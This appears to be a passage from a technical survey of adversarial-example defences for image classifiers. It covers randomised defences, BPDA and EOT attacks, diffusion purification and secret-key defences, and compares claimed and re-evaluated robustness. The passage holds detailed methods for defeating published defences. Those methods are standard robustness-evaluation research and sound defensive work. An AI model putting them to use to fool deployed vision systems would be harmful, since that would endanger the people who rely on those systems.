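Averaging over draws still leaves the attacker with a bad gradient if the loss is very uneven around the image. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, found such uneven losses in four random defences and two non-random ones. They added small random changes to the current image, computed the gradient at each resulting image and followed the average. This method averages over nearby images, while EOT averages over the defence's randomness at one image, and the two work best together. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the method lowered the accuracy of a defence that adds correlated noise to the network from 39.0% to 10.8%. The defence's designers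 had used EOT in their own tests.

### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner chose nine defences, leaving out two with robustness proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. They attacked each defence under its own paper's threat model. On ImageNet, their attacks had to make the network give a randomly chosen wrong label.

| Defence | Type | Test | Accuracy under earlier attacks | Accuracy under their attacks |
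|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformations of Guo and colleagues | Model-agnostic | ImageNet, relative L2 0.01 | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Model-agnostic | ImageNet, L∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Model-agnostic | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Model-agnostic | MNIST, L2 about 4 | 70% to over 95% | 55% |
| Thermometer encoding | Model-specific | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
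| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Model-specific | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Model-specific | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | one-step attacks only | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detector that reads the model's inner layers | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | no successful attack | 5% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | Model-specific | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
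| Cascade adversarial training | Model-specific | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

Against the transformations of Guo and colleagues, the attack produced the chosen label on every image. EOT was enough for cropping and rescaling, and BPDA with the identity was enough for JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. Total variance minimization and quilting needed both. These two were the transformations that Guo and colleagues expected to hold, and combining non-differentiability with randomness did not save them. (A footnote allows that quilting may be stronger if its exact process stays hidden.)

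The designers of random resizing tested it against attacks on a small fixed set of resizing patterns and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". EOT made the classifier give the attacker's chosen label on every image, even though Athalye, Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten random draws.

Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off units in the network, with probabilities that depend on how strongly each unit responds. The original evaluation attacked it with a single step along the gradient from one random draw. An attack that averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step reduced accuracy to zero. Accuracy was under 10% when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the input in ten out of ten runs.

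PixelDefend's designers considered it too hard to compute gradients through the whole cleaning process. BPDA avoids that by skipping the process when computing gradients.

Defense-GAN resisted the attacks best. For defences like this one, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner suggest a third technique, reparameterization. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the cleaning step g leaves unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then ignore g and search over z. Using Defense-GAN's own generator as h, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits every time, with an average L2 change of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 without a defence.

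These digits would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN but not the real one, which searches for the closest image by gradient descent from random starting points. The search is imprecise, and it changed the adversarial digits enough to make the attack fail. An attack using BPDA then succeeded on 45% of images. The principle behind the defence had failed, and the remaining 55% accuracy came from flaws in its implementation.

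Adding obfuscation to adversarially trained networks did not help either. PixelDefend gave no extra robustness, and thermometer encoding made things worse, with 30% accuracy under attack compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the network against their own weak attack on the encoding, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

All four model-agnostic defences in the table lost much of their reported accuracy, and the only two that kept theirs were model-specific. The 2018 argument predicts the reverse. Nine papers from one conference can't establish a general rule about placement, especially as the two defences that kept their accuracy are both forms of adversarial training.

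### Transformations that move the image further

The identity is a good stand-in only if g(x) ≈ x. In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) tried to break this condition with a random, non-differentiable transformation intended to alter the image substantially without changing the classifier's answers. One of their two designs compresses the image, drops random pixels and shifts others. They gave the attacker full knowledge of it, citing Kerckhoffs's principle, and reported that BPDA combined with EOT succeeded less than 7% of the time after 10,000 rounds.

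This is a serious attempt to meet the right standard, but the evidence is weaker than the figure suggests. Qiu and colleagues tested only targeted attacks, which are harder for the attacker than untargeted ones. They also describe BPDA as if it required the identity function as a stand-in for the defence, but an attacker can choose a different one. Shifting pixels by known distances has a usable gradient, so the attacker could draw shifts at random, compute gradients through them and average the results. Qiu and colleagues invited others to design attacks on their defence.

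### How little the randomness had contributed

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether attackers need EOT to beat random defences. They reran published attacks with one random draw per step instead of many, and adjusted only the number and size of the steps.

| Defence | Gradients per image with EOT | Attack success | Gradients per image without EOT | Attack success |
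|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformations of Guo and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| The noise detector from *The Odds are Odd* | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

A random defence makes a new random draw each time it runs, so an attack that takes many small steps faces a different draw at each step. Changes to the input that help the attack under most draws accumulate, and the rest tend to cancel. Even an attack designed for deterministic defences therefore averages over the randomness, which in these defences was too weak to stop it.

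More randomness slows an attack down. When Gao and colleagues added heavy random noise to each image, a targeted attack that averaged gradients over ten draws of the noise succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for one that used the same number of gradients on single draws. But retraining the network to restore its ordinary accuracy makes its outputs more consistent across draws, which removes much of the protection.

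Gao and colleagues prove this trade-off for a simple case in which each input is a single number. The two classes follow normal distributions centred on 1 and −1 with standard deviation 1, and the classifier looks only at the sign. The defence adds a random number with mean 1, which also shifts the inputs off centre. Retraining moves the decision boundary to correct for the shift, and a majority vote over many draws removes the rest of the randomness. With a standard deviation of 1 for the added number and a budget of 0.5, their formulas give these results:

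| System | Ordinary accuracy | Share of those answers that survive attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random defence, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random defence with retraining | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retraining and majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, where the random defence helps at first but the benefit disappears as accuracy recovers. The last column counts all inputs, and there the random defence gets fewer right under attack than no defence at all, until the vote cancels its effect. The defence looks robust in the middle column partly because it already gets the vulnerable inputs wrong before the attack, and that column excludes them.

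Tests on photographs showed the same pattern. They used BaRT, a defence that applies several randomly chosen transformations in a row. After retraining, ordinary accuracy rose above 90%, and the attack succeeded almost every time.

Random transformations can still hinder an attacker who can send only a few queries, because noisy answers make it harder to search for an adversarial input. Gao and colleagues add that an attacker may be able to work out the transformation from the system's answers and average over its randomness offline.

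### Can known randomness help at all?

Randomness can still help a defender. In the earlier example with invented figures, a hidden coin toss between two defences raised the accuracy a defender could guarantee. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove a more general result of this kind in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*.

They treat the problem as a game with two classes. The defender chooses a classifier h, and the attacker chooses φ, a rule for moving each input by at most a fixed distance. The attacker tries to maximise

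$$R(h, \varphi) - \lambda\, \Omega(\varphi),$$

where R is the error rate under attack, Ω is the share of inputs that the attacker moves, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the price of moving them. (A second version charges for distance instead.) Because moving an input has a price, the attacker moves only those close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. The defender's best reply is to change the labels near the boundary, which gives the attacker new targets. No pair of choices is stable, so no fixed classifier is the best one against every attack.

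Now let h₁ be any fixed classifier and h₂ the best reply to the optimal attack on it. For each input, the system uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise. Pinot and colleagues prove that the mixture does strictly better than h₁ against its own worst attack whenever

$$\max(\lambda, 1-\lambda) < \alpha < 1.$$

In a small illustrated example, an attacker can flip eight points against an ordinary classifier and seven against an adversarially trained one. Against an even mixture of the two classifiers, two of the original eight points always flip and the other six flip half the time, as do three newly exposed points. The attacker therefore flips 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 points on average.

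The condition on α is restrictive when λ, the attacker's penalty for moving an input, is small. If λ is 5% of the reward for an error, the proof covers only mixtures that use h₂ less than 5% of the time, and the gain may be tiny. If λ = 0, no value of α qualifies. In their experiments, Pinot and colleagues used h₂ 20% of the time, which the theorem covers only if λ is between 0.2 and 0.8. An attacker who just wants one altered image to pass would hardly face a penalty that large.

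Pinot and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not randomise. This assumption barely weakens the proof, because an attacker who knows the mixture and moves second can use the best single attack, and no random choice among attacks does better on average.

Earlier work left open whether the game has a stable outcome when both sides may randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that it does, at least approximately, and that the duality gap is zero, meaning the value of the game is the same whichever side commits first. A defender who found the best distribution over classifiers could therefore publish it and lose nothing, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. The result does not establish how high the accuracy would be, and finding that distribution for real networks is a separate problem.

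### A mixture that looked robust

Pinot and colleagues built their mixture from an adversarially trained network and a second network trained on adversarial examples against the first. On CIFAR-10, the mixture had 55% accuracy under PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.031, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell only from 83% to 80%. The attack was adaptive, and because the mixture has two members, the attack used the exact average over them instead of an estimate from random draws.

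*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this average is the test's weak point. If both starting scores in the EOT example are raised from 0.05 to 0.25, following the mean gradient gives scores of 0.15 and 0.05, so both answers stay correct and the mixture appears perfectly robust. Attacking A alone gives −0.05 and 0.65, which fools the system half the time. An attack that follows the mean gradient targets the average of the two classifiers, so it may fool neither of them.

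Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the members of the mixture one at a time. For each, it estimates the nearest decision boundary and perturbs the input just enough in that direction to cross it. It keeps the new perturbation only if the mixture's average accuracy does not rise. For mixtures of linear classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC finds an adversarial example whenever one exists and every member classifies the original input correctly. PGD with the averaged loss has no such guarantee.

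They trained mixtures by the same procedure and compared the attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8 brightness steps:

| Network | Adversarial training alone, PGD | Mixture, PGD on the averaged loss | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

In every case the mixture did worse than its adversarially trained member alone, and the same happened with other datasets and in the L2 norm. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities of choosing each network, it was always best to use only the adversarially trained one. Giving PGD ten random restarts raised the ResNet-20 mixture's measured accuracy from 61.10% to 62.95%. Extra restarts should not make an attack weaker, so this was another sign that PGD was optimising the wrong objective.

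These results do not contradict the theorem, which concerns an exact best reply and an attacker who is penalised for each change. The second network only approximates that reply, and ARC's attacker faces no penalty. The results do overturn the experimental evidence that mixtures beat adversarial training. They also imply that EOT, the standard remedy for randomness, can overstate robustness. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded from their own attacks that defences rarely benefit from randomness unless it plays a principled part in the design, as in randomised smoothing, which uses noise to certify robustness.

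### Attackers who try again

Random defences are also vulnerable to repeated attempts, which average accuracy doesn't measure. If an adversarial image fools a random defence in 20% of draws, an attacker who can submit it ten times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Resubmitting the same image to a fixed classifier gives the same result each time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) finds that randomness can increase vulnerability to repeated attempts, and that defences often keep their robustness without it. It recommends avoiding randomness where possible, and otherwise testing a deterministic version of the defence as well.

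*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a designer can turn a random classifier into a deterministic one, with a loss under attack close to the original's, by fixing enough random draws in advance and building the new classifier from them. The deterministic classifier always gives the same image the same label, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an image, and testers can attack it without estimating an average over random draws.

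## Input purification since 2018

Fixed transformations such as cropping and quilting failed against informed attackers, whether or not they were randomised. Another way to purify an image is to train a network that turns suspicious inputs into ordinary-looking ones. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN worked this way, as do several later defences. The accuracies reported for these defences depend heavily on what the testers let the attacker know and how accurately they computed the attacker's gradients.

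### MagNet and its hidden autoencoders

Meng and Chen (2017) argued that a defence should not depend on any particular attack. They left the classifier unchanged and trained their defence, MagNet, only on ordinary images. It consists of autoencoders, which should reproduce ordinary images well and unusual ones badly. A detector rejects an input x if the reconstruction error ‖x − ae(x)‖ exceeds a threshold, which Meng and Chen set on MNIST so that each detector falsely rejected at most 0.1% of ordinary digits. If the input passes, an autoencoder reconstructs it and the classifier labels the reconstruction. This should pull a slightly altered image back towards ordinary ones before it is classified.

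When attacks targeted only the classifier, MagNet rejected or correctly classified at least 92% of adversarial examples on MNIST and at least 76% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who also knew the autoencoder's weights reduced accuracy to about zero. Meng and Chen thought it very hard to stop such an attacker, so they aimed for a weaker "grey-box" standard, in which the attacker knows everything except the autoencoder's weights.

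MagNet borrows the idea of a key from cryptography by training many different autoencoders and picking one at random. The CIFAR-10 test used eight autoencoders, trained with a penalty for resembling one another, and adversarial examples made against one at a time. Accuracy was about zero when MagNet picked the autoencoder that had been attacked and about 93% when it picked another. With a random pick it was about 81%, which is what a one-in-eight chance of a match predicts (7/8 × 93%). The test therefore measured how often the attacker guessed wrong, not whether one perturbation could fool all eight autoencoders. A choice among eight also amounts to a key of only three bits.

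Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked MagNet without knowing its key, the weights of the defender's autoencoders. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for one perturbation that worked against all of them. Their loss penalised every reconstruction that the classifier did not give the target label and every detector that raised an alarm. The resulting examples also fooled the defender's autoencoders 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average L2 change was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for an undefended classifier.

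MagNet's secret autoencoder is easy to replace, but doing so adds little protection. Autoencoders trained for the same task on the same data behave so similarly that an attack that works on some of them also works on a new one.

MagNet's independence from the attack also proved limited. According to *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018), an attack that favours small L1 changes weakened MagNet even when the attacker did not know about the defence.

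In the same paper, Carlini and Wagner broke a similar defence, APE-GAN. Their adversarial images were at an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before APE-GAN "cleaned" them and 5.8 afterwards. The attack had used the cleaning network to add to the distortion, which matters for later purifiers.

### A barrage of weak transformations

*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) returned to fixed transformations but combined many weak ones. The defence, BaRT, draws several from a large pool, including swirling, zooming, noise and JPEG compression, and applies them in random order with random settings. A single perturbation would have to work against a huge number of combinations.

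Raff and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew all this and used BPDA and EOT. They reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work. In the talk *Demystify Random Transform Defenses*, Sitawarin (2022) describes the improvement over adversarial training as a rise from 1.5% to 36%.

The threat model was sound, but the attack had a technical weakness. Raff and colleagues obtained gradients by training a small network to imitate each transformation. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner point out in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) that each output pixel of such a network depends only on input pixels up to 11 places away. Cropping and enlarging a 224 × 224 image moves pixels much further, so the network cannot imitate it. Chaining several poor imitations makes the gradient even worse.

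Raff and colleagues could not release their code, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 16 brightness steps.

| How the attacker computes gradients | Accuracy, 26 transformations | Accuracy, only the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation networks (with the identity for a few transformations) | 52.3% | 65.3% |
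| Identity throughout | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, imitation networks elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.1% |

The elaborate stand-in worked less well than treating the transformations as if they did nothing. An attack can therefore be weak even if it is adaptive and uses all the recommended techniques.

Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this type they could, using only differentiable transformations and an automatic search for the best settings. It classified 89.0% of unaltered Imagenette images correctly. Its accuracy was 70.8% under a standard EOT attack and 85.5% under AutoAttack combined with EOT, but 6.3% under their own attack, which used a different loss and a better optimiser for noisy gradients. On CIFAR-10, at 8 brightness steps, their attack reduced accuracy to 29.9%.

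They recommend that designers of random defences use only differentiable transformations, so that testers can measure robustness reliably. In 2018, Guo and colleagues had recommended non-differentiable transformations because these obstruct attackers, but such transformations obstruct the designer's own tests just as much.

### Training the cleaner against an informed attacker

AAA, the adversarially trained autoencoder of Vaishnavi and colleagues, avoids this problem because its training already uses gradients through the whole system. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10, it could also protect a classifier that was not used in its training.

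Without the autoencoder, PGD cut the new classifier's accuracy to 0% on MNIST (L∞ budget of 0.3) and 4.33% on Fashion-MNIST (L∞ budget of 0.2). The autoencoder raised accuracy to 85.33% on MNIST and 49.67% on Fashion-MNIST.

The Fashion-MNIST results help explain the failure on CIFAR-10. Vaishnavi and colleagues could train the autoencoder to make the classifier's output correct, to restore the original picture, or both.

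| Training goal | Familiar classifier, PGD | New classifier, no attack | New classifier, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.3% | 33.6% | 22.5% |
| Restored picture | 21.9% | 88.4% | 28.7% |
| Both | 64.0% | 74.4% | 49.7% |
| No autoencoder; adversarial training of each classifier | 62.2% | 79.1% | 61.3% |

An autoencoder trained only to make one classifier's answers correct turned pictures into patterns that people could not recognise. That classifier handled the patterns well, but a new classifier misclassified most of them even without an attack. The autoencoder had in effect become the first layers of the classifier it was trained with. The second training goal kept its output usable by other classifiers, but gave little robustness by itself. Combining the two goals was a compromise, and it protected the new classifier less well than adversarially training that classifier would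 have.

This suggests that a cleaner can provide robustness separately from the model only to the extent that it can work out what a picture shows and redraw it as an ordinary picture. Redrawing a digit more clearly may be enough on MNIST, but a photograph of an animal is much harder to interpret, and the cleaner would need to do much of the classification itself. The evidence for this explanation is thin, though, because it comes from the designers' own tests with one new classifier per dataset. A larger autoencoder or a more varied set of training classifiers might do better on CIFAR-10.

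### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models offered a much stronger cleaner. A diffusion model learns to generate images by reversing a process that gradually turns them into noise. In 2022 Nie and colleagues used one for purification in a defence called DiffPure. It first adds noise to the incoming image x:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\; n,$$

where n is standard normal noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen stopping point t increases. The model then runs the reverse process from that point. At each step, a network estimates the noise that is still present and removes a little of it, usually while adding a smaller amount of fresh noise. The classifier labels the final image.

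The added noise alone does not hide the perturbation. The linear classifier from the first section has 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a worst-case change of 0.031 per input. With α = 0.9, the perturbation shrinks to 0.029 per input, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. The noise is about eleven times larger per input, but its contributions to the score mostly cancel. It typically shifts the score by 0.18, while the perturbation shifts it by 0.90. The reverse process therefore has to remove the perturbation along with the noise.

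There is a theoretical reason to expect that it will. In the idealised case, as Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) explain in *DiffBreak*, the probability that the purifier turns x into a particular image x̂ is proportional to

$$p(\hat x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha\,\|\hat x - x\|_2^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right),$$

where p(x̂) is how likely x̂ is as a natural image. The purifier should return an image that is both natural and close to the input, and adversarial images are supposed to be unnatural. More noise weakens the second factor, so the purifier discards more of the perturbation but may also turn a cat into a dog.

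Kassis and colleagues object that the denoising network only approximates this ideal and can itself be attacked. An attacker who computes gradients through the entire process can find inputs that distort the network's estimates, so that the purifier itself produces the adversarial image. APE-GAN had failed in much the same way. Their theorem shows that an ordinary gradient attack acts on the whole denoising path as well as on the classifier, but only experiments can show how much accuracy the attack removes.

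### Why the gradients are costly and often wrong

To compute a gradient, software normally stores every intermediate result. A purifier runs a large network dozens or hundreds of times, so memory use grows with every step. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that five denoising steps can take up to 25 gigabytes for a 2-gigabyte diffusion model. Time is a problem too. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that one successful attack on a diffusion purifier took two days on two A100 graphics processors.

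DiffPure's designers tested it with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards but gives only approximate gradients. An attacker can get exact gradients with checkpointing, which stores only the image and the noise at each step, then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time and multiplying the gradients together. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) found that this kept memory use constant and about doubled the running time.

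Even checkpointing is easy to get wrong. Kassis and colleagues found errors in every earlier implementation they examined:

- Rounding in a common software library can make the recomputed steps run at slightly different times from the original ones.
- If the purifier's calculations depend on its random noise, the attacker has to reuse exactly the same noise on the way back.
- Too few random draws per gradient make the estimate unreliable.
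- Some purifiers compare the developing image with the input to guide the process, and standard software ignores this route from input to output unless the tester switches on second derivatives.

The last error had an extreme effect on the evaluation of MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. The attack in the original paper therefore had no meaningful gradient, and the paper reported 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the missing gradient path was restored, a majority vote over 128 purified copies classified 25.78% of images correctly, and all 128 copies were classified correctly for only 2.73% of images.

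Testing a purifier with BPDA instead of exact gradients can greatly overstate its robustness. In tests by Du and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8 brightness steps, DiffPure kept 86.08% accuracy against BPDA with EOT but 41.76% against PGD with exact gradients. They found almost the same gap for a version of an older purifier that takes 1,500 small random steps towards more probable images. Its accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% with exact gradients. Hill, one of Du's two co-authors, had helped to design that purifier.

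The computation needed for an attack does not protect a purifier as well as a secret key would. An attack with 100 steps and 20 draws per step runs the purifier 2,000 times for each image and also has to calculate gradients, while a defender who averages over 50 draws runs it 50 times. The attacker therefore does perhaps a hundred times as much computation as the defender. With a good cryptographic key, each additional bit doubles the attacker's work.

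### Claims and re-evaluations

DiffPure's reported accuracy also depends on how many times the tester purifies each finished adversarial image and what counts as a failure. An image that fools a random defence in 20% of draws, as in the earlier example, has an 89% chance of fooling it at least once in ten draws, but only a 0.6% chance of fooling it in a majority of them. Wang, Fu and colleagues argued in *DiffHammer* (2024) that testing one draw ignores attackers who resubmit the same image.

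The table gives results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8 brightness steps. The 2023 paper *DiffAttack* added a loss at intermediate denoising steps.

| Tester | Gradients | Purified copies per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's designers | Adjoint method | 1 | 70.64% |
| *DiffAttack* | Its own method | 1 | 46.88% |
| Du and colleagues, rerunning *DiffAttack* | The same | 50, averaged | 61.57% |
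| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 1 | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 10, all must be right | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 10, majority vote | 39.45% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 1 | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 50, averaged | 42.75% |

When Du and colleagues purified *DiffAttack*'s finished images 50 times, the defence's measured accuracy rose by almost 15 points. They warn that if a tester stops the attack at the first wrong answer, that answer may come from one unlucky random draw in the purification. Tests can therefore make randomised defences look too weak as well as too strong.

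The two results for exact gradients with votes or averages are close, although the classifiers differed. Kassis and colleagues used 256 images and Du and colleagues used 510, so chance alone could explain a three-point gap. For attackers who can resubmit, DiffHammer's attack with corrected gradients left 10.16%, which is lower than the 17.19% figure.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) had already tested diffusion-based purifiers with a 200-step PGD attack that averaged each gradient over 20 draws. To save memory, the attack used fewer denoising steps to compute the gradient. Kassis and colleagues report that this approach reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of GDMP, a guided purifier, to 24.53%. Their own exact gradients reduced it to 19.53% on a single draw.

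On ImageNet, at 4 brightness steps, the DiffPure paper reported accuracy under attack of 40.93% with ResNet-50 and 44.39% with WideResNet-50-2. Du and colleagues measured 22% and 34%, respectively, using 50 draws on 100 images. For WideResNet-50-2, Kassis and colleagues found 29.69% by majority vote over eight draws and 12.11% when all eight had to be right.

Kassis and colleagues also replaced the norm budget with a limit on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people. Their attack makes broad, smooth changes, which the purifier's noise does not mask well. DiffPure kept only about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with a majority vote over 128 draws. Such changes can exceed 8 brightness steps, so the result does not refute the claim about L∞ attacks, but it shows how narrow that claim is. Guo, Frank and Weinberger's low-frequency attack had shown the same for JPEG compression.

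### Purification in 2026

Newer purifiers are tested against better-informed attackers, but the tests vary in quality. *PurSAMERE* (2026) gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence, including the random number generator and its seed, which makes the defence deterministic. This fully meets Kerckhoffs's standard, but the attack uses BPDA, which made DiffPure look twice as robust as it was. *NADD* (2026) is more promising because it limits purification to 38 steps, few enough for testers to compute exact gradients.

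*TARO* (2026) tests its purifier against the low-frequency attack of Kassis and colleagues. A version of DiffPure scored 0.0% under that attack and TARO did substantially better, but TARO's own designers ran the test, and it covered 64 images.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applies diffusion purifiers to the screenshots that AI agents read, and attacks the purifiers with exact gradients averaged over noise draws. It also tests a longer version of the attack with one restart, which lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, so the original attack had not converged on the second. At a budget of 128 brightness steps, the two purifiers still scored 30% and 35%. An attacker with that budget could turn every page uniform grey, so a stronger attack probably exists unless these scores are close to chance.

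DiffPure is still the best-tested purifier. With the whole system public and many draws per image, it keeps about 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8 brightness steps, while an undefended network keeps almost none. Users can add it without retraining their classifier. However, *DiffAttack* reported in 2023 that the best defences without diffusion kept roughly 65% in the same setting. If the system relies on a single draw and the attacker can try ten times, DiffPure's accuracy drops to between 10% and 17%.

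## Defences that rely on a secret key

The most literal way to follow Kerckhoffs's principle is to publish the whole defence and hide only a key. Taran and colleagues designed theirs on this basis. In most earlier defences, they observed, the attacker knows as much as the defender or can easily find it out, so the defender has no advantage in information. A key is meant to provide one. Their defence works as follows:

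1. Draw a random key k, which fixes a transformation P. In the experiments, P rearranges the 784 pixels of a small picture in an order that depends on k.
2. Apply P to every training image and train an ordinary network E on the scrambled pictures.
3. To classify a new image x, scramble it with the same key and choose the class with the highest output in E(P(x, k)).

P only has to be independent of the data, so that nobody can work it out from the training images. It does not clean its input. Every classifier should have its own key, so each self-driving car, for instance, would carry a different network.

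Taran and colleagues assume a grey-box attacker who can query the system and lacks only the key and the system's internal values. They concede that an attacker who could see the scrambled image would easily discover the key or train a differentiable stand-in for P.

They measured error rates on 1,000 test images per dataset:

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary network, attacked | Keyed network, no attack | Keyed network, attacked |
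|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner L2 | 100% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner L0 | 100% | 3.0% | 14.5% |
| MNIST, FGSM | 92.1% | 1.4% | 18.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini-Wagner L2 | 100% | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | 60.6% | 11.2% | 27.5% |

The tests used much weaker attacks than the stated attacker could make. The adversarial examples apparently came from an ordinary network with no permutation, so the last column measures how well they transfer to a network trained on permuted images. Taran and colleagues left gradient-free attacks to future work, although their attacker can query the system freely.

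### The number of keys is not a measure of security

There are 784!, or about 10¹⁹³⁰, ways to rearrange 784 pixels, so an attacker cannot realistically guess the key. But rearranging pixels does not change the size of a perturbation in any of the usual norms. If a perturbation fools the classifier E on the scrambled image, unscrambling it gives a perturbation of the same size that fools the whole system, so the key can make adversarial examples harder to find but cannot remove them.

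For some classifiers it does not even hide them. Take a linear classifier with score w·x and train it on scrambled images. Training produces the same weights in scrambled order, and

$$P(w) \cdot P(x) = w \cdot x,$$

so the keyed classifier is the same function as the ordinary one, whichever of the 10¹⁹³⁰ keys the defender drew. An attacker can train an ordinary copy, attack that, and succeed without learning anything about the key. The same holds, apart from chance differences between training runs, for a standard network whose first layer connects every pixel to every unit. Taran and colleagues used convolutional networks, which start by looking at small neighbourhoods of pixels. Scrambling destroys those neighbourhoods, so the network has to learn unusual features, and any protection comes from these.

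An attack can sometimes succeed without the key. Suppose a system cuts each picture into 16 blocks and shuffles them in an order set by the key. There are 16!, or about 2 × 10¹³, possible orders, roughly as many as a 44-bit key has values. If the attacker adds the same faint pattern to every block, shuffling swaps identical pieces of the perturbation, so it reaches the network unchanged under every key. If the pattern also misleads most networks trained in this way, the attacker doesn't need to know the order. To find such a pattern, the attacker can train a few networks with their own keys and attack them all at once, much as EOT averages over random draws. Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet's hidden autoencoders in the same way.

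### Shuffling pixels inside blocks

Hitoshi Kiya's group at Tokyo Metropolitan University developed a keyed transformation for colour photographs. It divides each photograph into square blocks, lists the colour values in each block and rearranges every list in the same secret order. A 4 × 4 block has 48 values, which can be arranged in about 10⁶¹ orders.

MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, applied a key-based defence to ImageNet. They took a public vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images and trained it further on shuffled images. They intended the defence for phones and cars, with a separate model and key for each device.

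The experiments compared two ways of doing the extra training. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 86.6 million parameters, while LoRA, which takes less compute, trains only about 1.4 million. The attacker knew the method, the data and the public model, but not the key or the final weights. One attack used adversarial examples computed on the public model. In the other, adaptive attack, the attacker fine-tuned a copy with a guessed key and attacked the copy. The table gives robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4 brightness steps. The undefended model scored 85.1% without an attack and 0% under attack.

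| Block size | Possible keys | Full, public model | Full, guessed key | LoRA, public model | LoRA, guessed key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | about 10⁶¹ | 78.76% | 81.45% | 78.44% | 51.56% |
| 8 × 8 | over 10³⁵⁶ | 78.84% | 80.68% | 78.69% | 7.62% |
| 16 × 16 | over 10¹⁸⁸⁴ | 78.69% | 79.58% | 78.96% | 0.73% |

In the last column, security falls as the number of keys rises, and the attacker could succeed with a wrong key. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect this happens because LoRA does not let the model's first layer fully adapt to the shuffle.

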